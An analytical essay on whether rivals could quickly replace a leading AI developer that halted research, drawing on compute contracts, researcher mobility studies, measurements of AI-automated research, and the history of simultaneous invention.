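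*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the companies' filings and announcements, which show that the deal with Anthropic more than doubled in size within six months.

| Date | Capacity | Price | Earliest notice to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6 (announcement) | All of the Colossus 1 data centre, over 220,000 Nvidia chips | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| June 12 (SpaceX filing) | About 325,000 chips at two sites | $1.25 billion a month | After three months |
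| October 26 (Anthropic filing) | Number not given, full delivery expected in December | About $3.1 billion a month | January and March 2027 |

The October agreements run into 2029 and could cost Anthropic up to $120.5 billion. Either side can end them with 90 days' notice after the initial periods.

The chips changed hands quickly. In its June filing, SpaceX described May and June as the months when capacity would build up, so a rival could take over some 325,000 chips within about two months of the announcement. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100, the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 could in principle do 10^26 operations in about 13 days. Most of the 2026 Claude models needed fewer operations than that.

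The transfer was also large for Anthropic. SpaceX's biggest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in total on compute and infrastructure that quarter, so about half apparently went to a competitor.

The case gives both hypotheses some support. Owning chips was clearly not enough, since xAI had more than it could use well and was still about five months behind the frontier in August, while Anthropic led with too few. But Anthropic was willing to pay a rival billions of dollars a month for more chips, though its most visible shortage was in serving customers, not in research.

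If Anthropic withdrew, SpaceX would expect to find another buyer for the computing capacity. It told the US securities regulator in June that the capacity could "easily be redeployed to other customers", or used for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to say this, since it was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic, but the claim is believable because demand is growing faster than supply.

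### Obstacles to moving chips

Contracts would slow the transfer by several months. If Anthropic shut down today, it could not give SpaceX notice until January on one agreement and March on the other, so it would keep paying for the chips until early April and the end of May, respectively. It could release them sooner only if SpaceX agreed to end the contracts early or let Anthropic pass the capacity on to someone else.

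Much of the capacity Anthropic has arranged for later years does not exist yet. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that carry termination rights. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of this before October 2027. Some suppliers need to borrow against these contracts to build. If Anthropic left, they might lose their financing and build less, which would slow its rivals too. Demand is strong, so other customers would probably replace many of the contracts, but perhaps later or on worse terms.

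A rival may also be unable to make good use of the chips it gets. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. These problems are serious for large training runs, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. They matter much less for serving customers, where small groups of chips can work separately. Colossus 1 may therefore have been worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX.

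Anthropic also uses several kinds of chips, including Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's chips. Google could use the TPUs immediately, but a company whose software runs only on Nvidia chips would have to adapt it first. In a filing quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" but warns that leased equipment might suit its needs poorly if they change. A rival that took over equipment chosen for Anthropic would face the same risk.

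A rival that rents a working data centre gets its power supply along with the chips, which makes the site more valuable. Developers increasingly arrange their own power stations instead of relying only on the grid, and Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation of this kind. If the data centre stands idle, the rival can still order new chips, but it may have to wait for a site with enough power to run them.

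## Where the researchers go

Chips are of little use to a rival without people who know how to use them, and the obvious people to hire would be researchers from the company that withdrew. The field would lose little of their work if they regained their old productivity within weeks of changing jobs, but if much of their success depended on particular colleagues and tools, some of that productivity would be lost whoever hired them.

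### What researchers take with them

Researchers who change jobs keep their general skills and remember which methods worked. They can't legally take their old company's code, data or unreleased models. They may also lose what economists call *team-specific capital*, the skills and knowledge that help only when working with particular people. Two engineers who have managed several training runs together may know which problems each is likely to miss, but neither can use that knowledge on a new team.

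Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, measured this loss by studying what happened after 4,714 American inventors died at 60 or younger. They matched each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for as many patents, then compared the two groups' co-inventors. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than the comparison group, and their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower.

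The damage was mostly limited to people who had worked closely with the dead inventor, and disruption to the employer didn't explain it. Jaravel and colleagues also found that collaborations became more valuable as inventors learned over several projects how to work together. A team that loses a member can therefore rebuild some of that value, but it takes more than one project.

Studies in other settings have found similar effects. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, studied doctors who performed either of two heart procedures and the doctors who cared for the patients afterwards. One standard deviation more shared experience between them reduced deaths within 30 days by 10 to 14%. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, studied how the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists affected those who stayed in Germany. Losing good colleagues from the same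 department had no measurable effect on them, but losing co-authors did.

Bankruptcies resemble a shutdown more closely than deaths do, because everybody loses the same employer at once and former colleagues can still move together. *Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye, 2024) covers American inventors from 1980 to 2015. Inventors whose employer filed for bankruptcy were 3 to 4% less productive in the ten years after the filing than in the ten years before, and their productivity fell most in the first three years. Patent output fell 6% more for inventors who had shared all their patents with colleagues than for those who had shared none, and citations per patent fell 10% more.

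Inventors who worked in teams did better if another industrial company bought their bankrupt employer, and worst if it was liquidated. Many former collaborators ended up at the same new employer, especially if they had produced valuable patents together. A rival that hired whole teams from a departing AI developer could probably avoid much of the loss, and the largest AI companies can afford to.

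A loss of 3 to 4% over ten years adds up to about four or five months of an inventor's usual output. If AI researchers lost that much all at once, just after a shutdown, it would matter because the delay is also measured in months. Yearly patent data can't show whether the loss is concentrated this way.

### How long it took in AI

AI researchers have changed employers in large groups several times since 2021. How long they took to produce a competitive model depended heavily on what the new company already had.

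| Who moved | Where and when | What followed | Time since the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven OpenAI staff | Founded Anthropic, early 2021 | Claude on sale in March 2023, first place on the ECI in March 2024 | About two years, then three |
| Eleven researchers, several from Google and OpenAI | Founded xAI with Elon Musk, 2023 | Grok 4 led some public benchmarks in July 2025 | About two years |
| Most of Inflection's roughly 70 staff | Microsoft, March 2024 | MAI-1-preview in August 2025, well behind the leaders | 17 months |
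| Character.AI's two founders and about 30 researchers | Google, August 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro briefly took first place in spring 2025 | Almost eight months |
| Dozens of researchers, mostly from OpenAI and Google | Meta, summer 2025 | Meta still about six months behind in August 2026 | 13 months |

Anthropic's founders included leading contributors to GPT-3, but they still needed three years to overtake OpenAI. They first had to raise money, hire staff and build their own training software. Meanwhile, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 without them and built the longest lead on record. Much of what made OpenAI successful evidently stayed there when they left.

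Character.AI's founders had a much easier start. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had helped to invent the Transformer at Google, and he returned there as a technical leader of Gemini. Google already had the chips, the code and a large team. The eight months are therefore a poor measure of Shazeer's contribution, since Google might have taken first place anyway, but they suggest that new arrivals needn't slow a good team down.

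Meta also had money and chips but didn't get the same result. After Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive to run a new superintelligence lab, and offered researchers enormous pay packages. A year later, its best model was still about six months behind the leading models. Meta may have gained ground, since it had started well behind, but hiring top researchers from several companies did not quickly recreate the teams they had left.

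Microsoft's 17 months are harder to interpret because they partly reflect a lack of urgency. Until late 2025, its contract with OpenAI restricted its own work on the most advanced systems, and it could sell OpenAI's models in the meantime.

The largest potential move was from OpenAI to Microsoft. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. The board brought Altman back before anybody moved. If the employees had gone, they would have kept their colleagues and leaders, and Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology. Microsoft could probably have resumed OpenAI's work within months.

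### xAI after its founders left

All 11 of Musk's co-founders at xAI had left by the end of March 2026. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reports that the departures began slowly and then sped up. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced his departure on February 10, 2026, and Jimmy Ba resigned within 24 hours. Manuel Kroiss, the head of pretraining, and Ross Nordeen were the last to leave. By then Musk had written that xAI was "not built right first time around", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

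SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in early July, a little over three months after the last departure. That release counts against the strongest version of The Next Web's conclusion that no amount of capital can rebuild a research culture after the people who created it have left. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that Grok 4.5 was the first model the company had trained with Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. SpaceX also replaced some of the lost expertise by buying Cursor.

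Grok 4.6 followed on August 12. According to Hall's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026), the company claimed the model matched GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On Epoch AI's index, it was still five to six months behind. Outside estimates of xAI's lag that spring had ranged from about three to seven months, so losing the last founders did not obviously widen the gap.

The September model, Grok 4.7, is better evidence of recovery. It has a new base model, which pretraining produces, and the company released it just under six months after its head of pretraining left. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 on legal and chip design benchmarks in the company's own tests, but trailed GPT-6 Astra on chip design. Kroiss's team may have done some of the preparation before he left.

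This case shows that a developer can lose its founding researchers and keep improving if it still has its chips, its code and most of its other staff. It doesn't show what happens when everybody leaves. The founders may still have been important, since xAI was closer to the frontier in mid-2025, when most of them were still there. But some may have left because the company was slipping, so their departures could be a result of its problems as well as a cause.

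A developer that stopped research but stayed in business might lose people in a similar way, starting with its best. Baghai, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Talent in Distressed Firms*, found that Swedish companies approaching bankruptcy lost the workers with the highest cognitive and other skills. If the same happened at the leading developer, rivals would gain its strongest researchers early, and those who remained would find it harder to restart the work later.

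### When experts disappear from a field

Some of a departing leader's researchers might stop working on frontier AI altogether. Research on the deaths of eminent scientists gives some idea of what the field would lose. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined what happened to co-authors after 112 leading life scientists died suddenly. Their quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The fall was larger for co-authors who worked on similar topics to the scientist who died, but no larger when that scientist had been well connected to research funders, so the co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas more than a useful contact.

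A later paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined what everyone else did in the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in those specialities than in comparable ones. Researchers who had never worked with the scientists who died published 8.6% more, often drawing on ideas from outside the speciality, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. After five years, these researchers had fully made up for the collaborators' lost papers.

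Newcomers may have held back while the star was alive because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. A leader's exit from frontier AI could similarly encourage other companies to try for first place. But building a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of equipment, whereas a biologist can enter a new speciality with a modest grant. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to "big science" fields dominated by a few large teams. An effect that takes five years would also come too late to help with a target two years away.

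Many of the scientists who left Nazi Germany continued their work elsewhere. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost facilities to Allied bombing. A 10% loss of scientific talent lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered. The four-to-one ratio probably doesn't apply to AI, because chips matter far more to an AI developer than buildings did to a mathematics department. The difference in recovery might still apply, because a company can reorder chips more easily than it can reassemble a research group.

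Researchers who leave one country can increase invention in the country they move to. Moser, Voena and Waldinger found in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* (2014) that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the research fields of chemists who had fled to the United States, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The increase lasted into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). It came mainly from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, while existing inventors did not become more productive.

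The effect on students was large too. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) found that doctoral students in mathematics were 10 percentage points more likely to become full professors if their faculty's quality was one standard deviation higher. AI developers also rely on senior staff to train junior ones. Both effects take years to develop, so they matter for the long-term pace of AI but hardly at all for how soon the next few models arrive.

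The German case suggests that a withdrawing developer's loss of talent is a poor guide to the field's loss. Rivals would hire many of its researchers, and the rivals already know the subject, unlike the American chemists who were new to the émigrés' fields.

### New laboratories or existing ones

People disagree about what the staff of the leading AI developers would do if those companies closed. Some expect a shutdown to lead to several new laboratories, because many of the researchers badly want to build more capable AI, investors now believe in it, and far less impressive founders have raised billions of dollars. Supporters of this view sometimes cite the break-up of Standard Oil, which they credit with innovations in drilling.

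The other side compares a frontier laboratory to the Manhattan Project. Such a laboratory needs talent, money, determined leadership and a shared plan in one place, and good researchers often lack the skills to organise the rest. On this view, the same people spread over ten small companies would advance more slowly than they did together, and some would drift into ordinary commercial work.

Recent start-ups suggest that raising money is the easiest part of starting a new lab. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and had raised $1 billion by September. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines with several other OpenAI alumni, and the company raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had a model of its own. Neither company has set a record on the ECI. Thinking Machines has since released a model,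 Inkling, but two of its co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

As the seeding argument claims, researchers who leave a leading laboratory can eventually build a better one, as Anthropic's did. But that took Anthropic three years, even though it started when a frontier model cost far less to train. Former employees of a closed AI developer would also have neither its chips nor its code, whereas Standard Oil's successors inherited its wells and refineries. New laboratories would therefore do little to shorten the delay in reaching a target 24 months away, though they could become competitors later.

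The Manhattan Project comparison is most persuasive if every leading developer closes. If only one closes, its researchers can join two other companies that already have leaders, equipment and a plan, so they don't have to organise anything themselves. This makes a single company easier to replace than the whole group.

### Who would stay out

The number of researchers who joined rivals would depend on why the company stopped. If a board halted research against the staff's wishes, most might leave for a competitor, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. If the staff agreed that the next model was too dangerous to build, more of them would refuse to build it elsewhere. The company could also keep some researchers by moving them to safety research, as Anthropic has begun to do during its current pause.

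Nobody has measured how many researchers would refuse. The July 2026 employees' letter about preparing for a slowdown suggests that concern is widespread. But most signatories presumably kept working, and many would think it pointless to leave the field on their own, for the same reason their employers think a unilateral pause is pointless. A few refusals could still matter if they came from the people who knew the most about training the leader's best models.

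The law would do little to stop Anthropic or OpenAI staff from moving to other developers. Both companies are based in San Francisco, and California enforces almost no non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to join a competitor for a set period. Google DeepMind is based in London, where courts can enforce reasonable non-competes, and it has reportedly used terms of up to a year for some researchers. A 12-month ban would keep a researcher from joining a competitor for half of the 24 months to the target.

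Such bans can also make researchers less productive once they return to work. Baghai and colleagues found that non-competes made inventors who had worked in teams less likely to work with their old colleagues again after a bankruptcy, and that these inventors' productivity fell further in states that enforced the agreements.

Employees usually earn company shares over several years, which gives them a reason to stay. A withdrawal that cut the share price would weaken that reason, and competitors could then make very attractive offers. Meta has reportedly offered top researchers as much as $300 million over four years, according to The Next Web. But employees who have already sold valuable shares can afford to retire, start a company or wait. eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* predicted that more founders would leave xAI because its merger with SpaceX had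 made their stock options so valuable.

### What the rivals would gain

Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, offers a rough idea of how much the new staff would help. Suppose again that three equal companies lead the field and one shuts down. If all its researchers join the other two, split evenly, each rival has 1.5 times as much labour and its pace is multiplied by 1.5^0.55, an increase of about 25%. If only half of them join, the increase is about 13%, and if a quarter do, about 7%.

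The delays below are in months, for a runner-up two months behind and a target the leader would have reached in 24 months. They are based on the assumptions that the new staff contribute nothing until they have settled in and then work as well as they did before, and that the rivals get none of the leader's chips.

| Share of researchers who join rivals | Productive at once | After 6 months | After 12 months |
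|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A quarter | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Half | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| All | −3.2 | −2.0 | −0.8 |

If half the researchers join rivals and need six months to settle in, the gain slightly more than cancels a two-month lag. These figures probably overstate the gain. Labour in the formula includes work by AI systems, so increasing the number of human researchers by half raises total labour by less than half. Rivals would also have to divert existing staff to train the newcomers, and without more chips, more people would be waiting to run experiments.

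## When AI systems do the research

A rival that hires a departing developer's researchers doesn't get the AI systems that helped them. If those systems do much of the research, the leading developer may be harder to replace than one would expect from its staff and chips. But automation could also make it easier to replace, because every developer would depend less on a few scarce people.

### How a lead could compound

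The argument for a lasting lead starts with the leader's best unreleased model. The leader uses it to write code, run experiments and find bugs, so the next model arrives sooner. That model is a better research tool, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, expresses this as

speed = φ(F) × (research compute)^ε

where F is the capability of the developer's best model, φ(F) is how productive research is with a model that good, and ε is how strongly speed responds to computing power. Gan assumes that, on the same chips, AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything does research ten times as fast as AI that has only just automated software engineering.

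On any given date the leader has better AI tools for research, so it moves faster and the capability gap grows. If the leader then halts, its rivals have further to go and weaker tools to work with. But a follower's tools are as good as the leader's were at the same level. Gan's equation implies that a follower with the same research compute at each stage stays the same number of months behind. Growing chip supplies make it easier to match that compute. In Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its chips on research instead of half.

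Followers can also buy access to the leader's released models, though this mostly helps companies that are far behind. If Anthropic held back its Mythos-class model for almost four months, a rival whose finished models were three months behind Anthropic's would have built a slightly better one by the time Anthropic's went on sale.

Companies that have plenty of chips but too few good researchers, as xAI seems to have had, might gain the most from automating research. They could run thousands of automated researchers on those chips instead of competing for the people who leave Anthropic or OpenAI.

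### Two developers three months apart

Suppose a follower always does what the leader did three months earlier. If the leader gains 14 ECI points a year, the follower stays 3.5 points behind. Now suppose instead that the leader's speed is 14 points a year today and doubles every year. After t years, the gap is

(14/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−1/4)) × 2^t = 3.2 × 2^t points

| Date | Lag in months | Gap at constant speed | Gap with speed doubling every year |
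|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| In one year | 3 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| In two years | 3 | 3.5 | 12.9 |
| In three years | 3 | 3.5 | 25.7 |

If the leader withdraws in two years, the follower needs three months to reach the leader's final level, whether or not progress accelerates, and it reaches every later level three months late too. With accelerating progress, three months is worth 12.9 points, about as much as the frontier gains in 11 months at today's speed. The withdrawal gives people three more months to prepare for a given level of AI in both cases, but it lowers AI's capability on a particular date much more if progress accelerates.

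The three-month delay depends on the follower matching the leader's old speed at each level. If the speed-up came from chips or tools that both developers get at the same time, the follower would close the 12.9-point gap in 2.6 months. If the follower were 20% slower than the leader at each level, perhaps because its methods were worse, it would be 6.8 months late in reaching a target the leader would have reached in another year. Automated research therefore lengthens the delay only if the follower benefits less from it than the leader did.

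### What the developers have measured

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude models did the rating, and people supervised the work. The figure measures who directs the work, not how fast the company moves. If people did the other 74% at their old speed and none of it could be skipped, the company would move at most 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

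OpenAI measures how often its agents finish tasks researchers give them. OpenAI's November post, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code to serve models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these rates don't show what share of all research the agents could do.

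OpenAI's earlier post of the same title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), put the agents' total working time at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, the agents had worked less than the humans. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work, and people decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than these measures might suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottlenecks. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had many more chips than a year earlier.

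Google DeepMind looked at results instead, and in October it reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's account, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

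In an interview that The News International covered on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. His claim and the October report could both be right. AI could be doing a lot of the work on each model while the index rises at its old rate, if further gains are also getting harder to find. Progress could also have sped up since October. But the October report is better evidence on whether Google has accelerated, because it has data on the pace of progress.

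### Whether Anthropic is pulling away

The most detailed outside study is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took 11 weeks and drew on internal data and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

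Thomas Kwa of METR reached a similar figure from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. If coding had taken half of researchers' time and they could not progress without doing the other half, even instant coding could only have doubled their output. Kwa infers from the eightfold rise that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate overstates the gain if much of the additional code tests ideas that weren't worth testing before.

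If Anthropic doubled its speed and OpenAI did not, Anthropic's lead should be growing quickly. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives METR's faster trend as 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the ECI. A developer improving at that rate would gain 15 points a year on one that stayed at 14. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's best model scored 150 at the start of October 2025, and Anthropic's scored about three points less. A year later, both companies' best models scored 169. Anthropic had gained only about three points on OpenAI, which had itself improved by 19. OpenAI evidently sped up too, without Anthropic's internal models.

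These scores cover only released models, and Anthropic could have a larger lead in unreleased ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the speed of progress. A continuing acceleration is hard to deny once the internal models are included.

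Anthropic's speed-up may also have a less dramatic explanation than AI doing the research. After METR published its assessment, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each doubled their speed once, OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic in late 2025. Epoch AI had found the 2024 acceleration on three of four measures, and coding agents were too weak at the time to explain it. Anthropic's speed-up might then come from the same advance in reinforcement learning, a year later. If so, it shows a method spreading between companies and is little evidence about whether leads compound. METR's judgement that AI is responsible for most of the speed-up rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't settle the question.

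### The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity, the logarithm of roughly how many equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives this figure for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

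Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity itself fell 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

OpenAI did not become seven times faster at building capable models. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which gave o3 much of its advantage over GPT-4o. The slow early period also makes the later one look more dramatic. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

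gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the sudden change has an ordinary cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described one of that spring's models in similar terms. This seems at least as likely as a sudden contribution from AI researchers, and it would mean that part of the fast decline is a one-off. Whichever explanation is right, OpenAI made these gains in its own pretraining, so they would probably have happened without Anthropic.

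### When early leads last

Leads can compound even if AI does none of the research. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND research report (Sytsma, 2026), models two rival economies that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, which provides experience for improving the AI and profits for buying more chips.

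Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of assumptions and found two typical outcomes. In one, copying and the slow pace of investment erode the lead. In the other, feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows into lasting dominance. AI that speeds up its own development is enough to produce dominance, and so are the feedback loops that run through use and investment. A follower can do much more about the gap while it is small. It can still delay or prevent dominance that comes from use and investment, but intervention rarely works once self-improving AI drives the lead.

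If a company withdraws, its customers and their spending can move to rivals, so the investment loop would continue elsewhere. Rivals would not get its internal models unless it released or sold them. A lead built on revenue should therefore be easier to replace than one built on a private research tool.

Copying is probably easier between AI companies than between the economies in Sytsma's model, since companies hire each other's staff and rent chips from the same suppliers. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, which would make feedback stronger than it is now. Leading companies have so far behaved more like the converging case, with the runner-up staying around two months behind since early 2025. But most of that period came before agents did much research, so the pattern may not last.

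### Withdrawing before or after automation

If a leading developer withdrew today, AI would not yet have taken over most research. People still lead about three-quarters of the work at Anthropic, according to its August figures, and its researchers would be useful to rivals. That may no longer be true in two years. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Kwa's February 2026 model, summarised in METR's *Notes*, put 99% automation at about 2032. Todd's projection relies on a trend only a few months long, while Kwa's model predates most of this year's evidence.

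There may be no clear line between the two periods. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

After automation, a departing company's chips would matter more and its staff less. Suppose three equal companies lead the field, and the two that remain split the third's chips. If people do the research, their pace rises by 20%, by Greenblatt's formula. If AI does all of it, the pace rises by 50%, because the chips run the researchers as well as their experiments. If the departing leader was three months ahead of the runner-up and would have reached a target in six months, its withdrawal delays the target by 1.5 months before automation and not at all after it. If nobody uses its chips, the delay is three months in both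 cases.

That calculation assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers and the chips for experiments doubles the speed of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback into stages: better models provide more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and the added effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest claims that a shortage of chips for experiments would block the second stage, because progress has already roughly doubled in speed without hitting that limit. The limit could still appear later, and a leader's superior AI researchers would then spend much of their time waiting for experiments, making it easier for rivals with enough chips to keep up.

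What happens to the leader's last model would also matter more once AI systems do the research. A rival with access to it would then gain a research workforce as good as the leader's, rather than just a better coding assistant, provided the rival had the chips to run it. A company that wanted its withdrawal to cause a long delay would therefore have to keep the model away from rivals. If it stopped research but kept selling the model, those sales could cancel much of the delay.

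## Simultaneous invention as a base rate

Rivals could replace a leading developer even without its chips, staff or models if they were about to make the same advances anyway. The history of science has many examples of people making the same advance independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace each worked out natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell filed for his telephone patent on the same day as Elisha Gray. Sociologists call a discovery made independently by two or more people a *multiple*, and one with a single discoverer a *singleton*. If most discoveries are multiples, losing any one discoverer usually causes little delay. The share of multiples then gives a base rate, a first estimate of how replaceable a discoverer is before the particular case is examined.

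### The argument from history

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of independent discoveries, with 148 examples, in their article *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961 with the hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning discoveries made independently by more than one person. That would make singletons, which only one person makes, the cases that need explaining. Merton pointed out that scientists worry a lot about being first, presumably because they expect somebody else to get there soon. On this view, the historian John Hedley Brooke explains, a singleton is a discovery that others would have made if the first discoverer had not forestalled them.

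That idea is hard to test, because its supporters can claim that any discovery made only once would have been made again if others hadn't heard about it. Merton's best example avoids this problem. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after he died, so his success couldn't have led other scientists to stop looking, and they later made the same discoveries.

The law professor Mark Lemley makes the same case for technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), arguing that two or more teams invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. He thinks this happens because inventors respond to the same demand, get access to the same cheaper components and build on the same published knowledge. Most inventions are also small steps, and inventors tend to reach the next step soon after somebody has taken the previous one.

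### How chance produces multiples

Multiples don't require discoveries to be inevitable. Suppose many people each have a small, independent chance of making a certain discovery in a given period, and that on average μ of them succeed. The number of finders then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k finders is

e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

With an average of two finders, there is a 14% chance that nobody makes the discovery in that period, a 27% chance of one finder and a 59% chance of two or more. Removing one finder does not affect the others. Because there are many potential finders, the expected number of finders among the rest is still about two, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%.

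| Average number of finders | Nobody makes the discovery | Multiples, as a share of discoveries made | Another finder remains after one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% | 39% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 63% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% | 86% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% | 95% |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers, that this distribution fits the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas well. He concluded that if chance produces the multiples, it also leaves many possible discoveries unmade, and these never appear on a list. This may weaken the case for inevitability. A later analysis of 579 multiples again supported chance over both individual genius and the spirit of the age as the explanation.

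More recent data fit the Poisson distribution less well. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined 12,564 influential papers and three older datasets, including Merton's and Simonton's. In all of them, a few discoveries had far more finders than a Poisson distribution would produce. The average number of finders can therefore be misleading. If half of all possible discoveries averaged 3.9 finders and the other half 0.1, the overall average would be two, but discoveries in the second half would go unmade 90% of the time.

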